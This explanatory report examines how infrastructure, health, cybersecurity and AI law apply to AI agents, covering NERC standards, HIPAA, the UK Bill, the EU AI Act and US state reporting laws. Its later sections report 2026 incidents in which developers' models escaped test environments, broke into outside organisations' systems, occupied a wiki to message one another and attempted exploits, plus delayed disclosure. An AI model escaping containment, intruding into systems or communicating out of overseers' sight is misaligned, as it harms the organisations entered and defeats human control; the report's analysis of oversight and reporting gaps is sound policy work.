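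Including agents in the guidance would have had a limited effect, because the guidance is only advisory. The OCC won't criticise a bank for not complying, and it describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents, which could lead to better-suited guidance.

### Agents in an electricity control room

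The main security rules for the North American electricity sector are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). They become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. The standards classify systems as high, medium or low impact, and most of the detailed duties below apply to high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones.

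The standards cover a device, including its software and data, if the grid would suffer within 15 minutes of the device being "unavailable, degraded, or misused". A transmission company's agent that watches the load on power lines and opens or closes switches to prevent overloads clearly meets this test, but one that drafts next month's maintenance plan probably doesn't. An agent that only advises an operator is harder to classify, because the operator might follow bad advice within five minutes.

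#### Authorised personnel

Before giving people electronic access to the covered systems, the company must train them, confirm their identity and check seven years of their criminal history. These requirements apply only to people, and an agent can't go through them, so the company must control the agent as software.

It should still ask who can rewrite the agent's instructions. An engineer with that ability can influence the switches without logging in to the control system. The standards don't mention this kind of indirect access, but on a sensible reading she has access and needs the same checks as an operator, even if she works for the supplier.

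A separate NERC standard requires certified system operators in the positions that control the grid in real time. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an agent can't fill one of these positions. The company may automate some actions, as grid operators did long before AI, but it must keep a certified person in the control room.

#### System access

The rules on remote access depend on who starts the connection. When a person connects from outside the protected network, the company must use multi-factor authentication and route the connection through an intermediate system. Communication between two systems doesn't count as this kind of access. If an engineer asks an outside agent to check a substation, and the agent decides on its own to connect, the connection could arguably fall into either category. It is safer to treat it as the engineer's. Even if the company treats it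 as communication between systems, it must document its reason for allowing the traffic and block any traffic it hasn't allowed.

Change control requires a utility to keep a record of its installed software and authorise changes to it, which suits an agent on the utility's own servers fairly well. The standards fit a model in a supplier's cloud poorly because they assume that the utility can identify and protect each device. A cautious utility would therefore use a hosted model only for advice and not let it operate switches.

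#### Suppliers

The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires a plan for buying covered systems. The plan must cover matters such as notice of security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, checks that software is genuine, and control of the supplier's remote access. A related standard requires the company to be able to cut off a supplier's remote session, including a system-to-system session, so it needs a way to disconnect a supplier's AI agent quickly.

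CIP-013 is weaker than DORA in two ways. It doesn't cover the actual contract terms, so a company can comply by following its plan even if the supplier refuses some of its requests. The topics that the plan must cover also don't include notice that a model has changed.

NERC defines a cybersecurity incident as a malicious act or suspicious event, so a mistake by the agent may not count. But another standard requires companies to report a large loss of power to customers, whatever the cause, if it lasts at least 15 minutes. The threshold is normally 300 megawatts for large utilities and 200 for others. A company must therefore report a city-wide blackout caused by the agent, but may not have to report that the agent opened the wrong switch if an operator closed it a minute later.

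### Agents and patient records in US health care

The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects electronic health information. It binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the suppliers that handle patient data for them. Its access rule dates from 2003 but fits AI agents well, because it requires organisations to limit access to "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". A hospital therefore has to decide what its scheduling agent may see, and can't treat the agent as an extension of the clerk who uses it.

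The Rule has no separate section on vetting software, but it requires hospitals to analyze risks to patient data, identify each user uniquely, and record activity in systems that hold that data. Hospitals must also protect the data from "improper alteration or destruction". An agent that enters one patient's allergy in another patient's record has improperly altered that record in any ordinary sense. But the Rule's definition of integrity refers to changes made in an "unauthorized manner", so a hospital could make the same argument about permissions that a bank can make under DORA.

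#### Supplier contracts

A supplier that handles patient data for a hospital is a "business associate", and so is a subcontractor that handles the data for that supplier. Suppose company A supplies the scheduling agent, B hosts its model and C provides the cloud servers. If patient data reaches all three, all three must comply with the Security Rule. The hospital needs a contract with A, A needs one with B, and whichever company uses C's servers needs one with C. Each supplier must report security incidents to the customer it has the contract with.

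If A instead downloads a model and runs it without sending any data to the developer, the developer is not a business associate. If the agent sends a patient's name and diagnosis to an online tool that has no such contract, the hospital has probably disclosed the data unlawfully. It must then presume a breach and notify the patient, unless it can show that the data was unlikely to have been compromised.

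HIPAA's business associate contracts bind developers more directly than NERC's supplier rules do, because a developer that is a business associate is itself liable under federal law. But these contracts concern patient data, so one can satisfy HIPAA without any promise about how often the agent will schedule surgery correctly.

#### Continuity of care

HIPAA's Security Rule requires backups, a disaster recovery plan and an "emergency mode" plan, but the emergency plan only has to maintain the processes that protect the security of patient data. If an AI scheduling agent is unavailable for three days and operating theatres stand empty, the hospital may still have complied with the rule, provided all the records remained safe.

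Other rules partly fill this gap. Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, must have an emergency plan based on all types of hazard and run exercises twice a year. A hospital could use one of these exercises to practise scheduling a full day of operations without its agent. The Medicare rule doesn't require this exercise or set a maximum time for restoring the schedule.

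In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule. It would require a technology inventory and a procedure for restoring critical systems within 72 hours, and suppliers would have to tell customers within 24 hours of activating a contingency plan. These measures would help much more when an agent stops than when it keeps running but books the wrong patients.

### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

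The UK's 2018 cybersecurity regulations cover hospitals and electricity companies, and the government wants to expand them through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Lords was due to consider the House of Commons' response to its amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Once the Bill passes, its main duties will still need secondary legislation, and ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects them to take effect only around 2028.

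The Bill would bring data centres and managed service providers into the regulations. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers to essential services, according to Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation*. A company whose AI agents schedule operations at many hospitals could qualify.

Whether an agent's supplier would count as a managed service provider depends on what the agent does. The definition in Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* requires a contract, a connection to the customer's systems and "ongoing management" of the customer's IT. A supplier whose agent installs patches and resets passwords fits this definition well. If the agent only pays invoices, the supplier is connected to the customer's systems but probably isn't managing any IT.

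Organisations would have to send a first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. Business Quarter adds that the duty would cover significant incidents that affect the security of systems without immediately disrupting a service. An attacker who plants instructions in an agent's memory could cause such an incident before the agent acts on them. Managed service providers, data centres and digital service providers would also have to tell customers likely to have suffered from an incident.

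The government has begun to address agents specifically. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI warned of serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, 2026). He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving agents and said the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services.

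A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The two accounts are compatible, because investigating an incident could require access to a foreign developer. How much access the government gets will depend partly on secondary legislation, and it plans to consult the industry on that.

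Other critics think the Bill does too little. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that a House of Lords committee concluded that the Bill lacks necessary security standards and urged ministers to regulate more organisations and give regulators enough resources. Resources matter for overseeing agents too, because a regulator without technical staff will find it hard to challenge a hospital's claim that its agent is safe.

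### What it means to judge outcomes

The financial resilience rules have an advantage over general security law because they require results that can be tested. The UK rules require a bank to show that customers' payments can resume within 24 hours, and the bank can't answer a failed test by pointing to its policies. The EU's NIS2 directive requires "appropriate" controls, so a hospital and its supervisor can argue for months about whether the controls on an agent met that standard. NERC's CIP standards and HIPAA are closer to general security law in this respect because they mostly prescribe safeguards.

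Regulators can also act on outcomes without rules for the particular technology. In November 2023, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) barred DBS, the country's largest bank, from making non-essential IT changes for six months after repeated outages. A similar order could stop a bank from giving its AI agent new tasks until the agent performs its existing ones reliably.

This approach depends on the right limits, and in the UK and Australia firms set their own. A bank that sets a generous tolerance can pass its tests more easily. Supervisors can compare banks and challenge an outlier, but they have less to compare for agent errors than for outages. If one bank tolerates 50 misdirected payments and another 5,000, the difference may reflect their size, their customers or the error rate each bank's agent can achieve.

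Outcome rules also work poorly for harm that nobody measures. An insurer can pay every approved claim on time while its AI agent refuses slightly too many claims from people who write poor English. No service has stopped, and each refusal may look reasonable on its own. Consumer protection and equality law may apply, but a resilience test won't reveal the pattern unless the insurer decides to look for it.

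Tests at individual firms can also miss shared weaknesses. The Dubai paper warns that defensive actions that protect one firm can make disruption worse when many firms take them together. If forty banks switch to the same backup model on the same morning, they may overwhelm it even though each bank passed its own test. UK regulators could ask banks to name their fallbacks in their written self-assessments and then run one exercise in which they all switch at once.

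## What AI-specific law adds, and the 2026 agent break-ins

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies specifically to AI, but it imposes few duties on most companies that use agents. The Act regulates AI systems according to their use and general-purpose models according to their capability. An agent built on another company's model therefore comes under both sets of rules, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The company that supplies the agent is responsible for the system, and the model's developer is responsible for the model.

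### Which business agents are high-risk

The Act's main duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services and critical infrastructure. AI safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The European Commission says companies can develop and use most AI systems without additional legal obligations.

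The table applies Annex III to some common agents.

| Agent's task | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Paying invoices or repairing payments | No |
| Writing and testing code | No |
| Answering customers and issuing refunds | No, unless it helps decide on credit or on life or health insurance |
| Deciding home insurance claims | No |
| Scheduling operating theatres | Probably not, unless it also triages emergency patients |
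| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Assessing whether consumers can repay a loan | Yes |
| Switching power lines to prevent overloads | Probably, as a safety component |

The AI Act classifies an agent as high-risk based on its purpose, not on how much money it can lose. Because the Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, an agent that ranks twelve job applicants is high-risk, while one that releases €10 million of payments a day isn't.

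A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If a manager asks the company's general office agent to rank job applicants, a use its supplier never intended, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It then takes on the provider's much heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment before use.

Providers and deployers of other agents have only light duties. Every deployer, including the clothing wholesaler that NIS2 and DORA don't cover, must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. If an agent writes to customers, its provider must normally design it so that they know they are dealing with AI.

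### What deployers of high-risk agents must do

Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess consumers' loan applications. Under Article 26, the bank must:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
- assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor it, and suspend its use if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the bank controls them;
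- tell applicants that it is using such a system.

The duty to assign overseers goes beyond NIS2 and DORA, which don't require a person to oversee each system. The provider must also design the agent so that its overseers can override its decisions and stop it safely. Oversight must match the agent's risks, context and level of autonomy. That requirement is the closest EU law comes to regulating how much an agent may decide alone, but the Act doesn't specify how many loan decisions a person must check.

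If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must send its own report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The loan agent might, for example, reject nearly everyone from certain districts. Breaching EU obligations that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident, but A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft would count only significant, large-scale interference with those rights. The draft's examples include credit scoring that excludes people who live in certain places. One unfair rejection would probably not qualify. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition of a serious incident because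 the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

### How the Act relies on financial law

The AI Act avoids giving banks a second set of procedures. It treats a bank's duty to monitor a high-risk system as fulfilled if the bank follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The bank keeps the agent's logs with the records that financial law already requires, and its financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act too.

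This is convenient for banks, but the AI Act refers them back to financial law on how closely to monitor a loan agent, and financial law doesn't settle the question. The exemption doesn't cover human oversight, so a bank must still assign competent people to that task.

Article 73 also limits double reporting. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a bank built the loan agent itself and DORA's duties count as equivalent, it would report a dangerous outage only under DORA. Under the AI Act, it would still have to report large-scale discrimination, which DORA's incident test isn't designed to detect.

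### The delay until December 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have started to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reference page on the changes, the EU delayed the rules because technical standards and assessment bodies weren't ready.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
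| Supporting AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Managing the risks of the most capable models (Article 55) | Model developers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Oversight, monitoring and logs (Article 26), for Annex III uses | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
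| The same duties, for regulated products | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 has required providers of high-risk systems to report since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III but not the chapter that contains Article 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. On a literal reading, no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet, so providers of those systems have nothing to report. A supervisor could reply that the list of uses is already public, and that the provider of a recruitment agent knows that recruitment is on it.

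The Act also generally exempts systems that were in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could introduce its loan agent in November 2027 and argue that Article 26 doesn't apply to it. That argument would weaken once the bank replaced the agent's model or gave it new tools.

### Duties on developers of the most capable models

The delay doesn't affect Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of these models must address.

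These developers must evaluate their models, protect them against security threats, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the deadline as "without undue delay" and notes that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, make a developer withdraw a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The firm says the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

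Deployers benefit from Article 55 only indirectly. A developer that tests its model well should supply a safer one, but the incident reports go to the AI Office, not to the hospitals and banks whose agents run on the model.

### Models that entered other organisations' systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that three of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations (Faegre Drinker, 2026). In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

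Two earlier OpenAI incidents also became public in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that agents occupied a dormant website for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts, and used the site to pass messages to one another. In May, agents had used RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers reported that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless.

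### Who had to report what

Articles 26 and 73 would not have applied to these break-ins even without the delay, because the agents weren't doing high-risk work for a deployer. The developer's duty under the AI Act therefore depended on Article 55.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report on RubyGems. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) both report that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but Euractiv later wrote that it had not.

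Article 55 doesn't require a developer to warn the organisation its model has entered. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

When an agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the same tests under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR apply as for any other intrusion. The organisation may have less time to report than the developer. NIS2's early warning is due within 24 hours, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach.

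| Organisation | Duty to report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | AI Act, if the event is a serious incident | AI Office |
| Organisation entered | NIS2, DORA or GDPR, if covered and the test is met | The authority under each law |
| Customer of the organisation entered | The same laws, if its own services or data are affected | The authority under each law |
| Deployer whose agent uses the same model | None, unless its own systems or data are affected | None |

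Article 55 gives the deployer in the last row no right to learn what the model did. A hospital whose scheduling agent runs on that model would have good reason to check the agent's access rights, but it may first hear about the break-in from the news. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform users only about problems in their own products.

A model's developer may also never hear about an incident. Suppose a food wholesaler's agent guesses a supplier's password to check a price. The agent isn't high-risk, so the AI Act doesn't require the wholesaler to tell anyone. The developer can report only incidents it knows about. The Next Web points out that outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered what the company's agents had done on the German wiki.

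### Whether a break-in is a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face break-in meets this definition because it had none of these results. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

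Their conclusion about Hugging Face is plausible. The Act doesn't limit "property" to physical objects, and the intrusion compromised part of the company's infrastructure. The word "indirectly" can also cover the damage and cost that follow an intrusion. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, as Fischer and Presta acknowledge, but the guidelines aren't binding. A court could still decide that having to repair some servers isn't serious harm to property.

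A later break-in could fall outside the definition if, for example, an agent breaks into a software company's systems, reads technical files that contain no personal data, and leaves without changing anything. It is hard to identify any of the listed results in that case, even though the developer has lost control of its agent. The wiki case raises the same problem, because nobody has shown measurable harm.

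Such incidents can still be useful warnings. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face. The RubyGems incident happened about two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had reported the RubyGems incident promptly, the AI Office could have asked in May or June how the company contained its agents.

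GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, therefore recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, because the EU rules don't require them. It proposes more reliable ways to identify whose agent was involved and rules on what data developers must preserve, both of which would help an organisation whose systems an agent has entered.

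### The research exemption

Even a serious incident may fall outside the Act if it happened during research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes this as a structural gap, because a company that never intends to release a model may never become its "provider".

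The exemption only partly fits the Hugging Face case. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available, so OpenAI can't easily argue that a test of it took place before release. The argument is much stronger for the unreleased model, which OpenAI said was mainly responsible.

The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and defines it as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a simulation is not part of a planned trial, so the exclusion does not apply, even though Hugging Face is a real company.

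The Commission interprets the duty to manage risk more broadly. It told Soares that the duty applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. This interpretation is sensible in purpose, since a model can do harm before anyone sells it. But it fits the Act's wording less well, because the duty falls on "providers", whom the Act defines partly by their putting a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

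The exemption matters most for a developer's own tests, because it doesn't help the developer when a released model causes an incident in a customer's agent.

### The Commission's investigation

Despite these doubts, a Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, agrees that the Commission's powers are sufficient but told Soares that the AI Office needs more political support, resources and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that withdrawing a model would achieve much if the developer can switch to another. He suggested that regulators consider measures such as restricting models' internet access until developers fix safety problems.

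At the end of August the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. On 9 October its independent scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Days later, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

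The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That approach could let the Commission avoid proving that each break-in was a serious incident, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption.

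### Reporting rules in the United States

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such break-ins, according to Fischer and Presta. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours.

The definition covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. GovAI reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the threshold.

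| State law | Status in early December 2026 | Main deadline | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Developers only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Developers only |

The New York and Illinois laws shorten the deadline but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, so the faster deadline doesn't help when an event falls outside that definition. None of the three laws requires deployers to report incidents. California also accepts reports from the public, so a company that notices dangerous behaviour in its agent can report it voluntarily.

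Three proposals in Congress would also focus on developers, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law. The FRONTIER Act would establish federal oversight of developers without setting binding safety standards, and the MONITOR Act would require them to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither would fill the gap in deployers' reporting duties.

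The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company could then have a claim against the developer if a test agent damaged its systems. US anti-hacking law offers less help, since it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and an agent may have acted without anyone intending it. The proposal would not require the company to report mistakes by the agents it uses.
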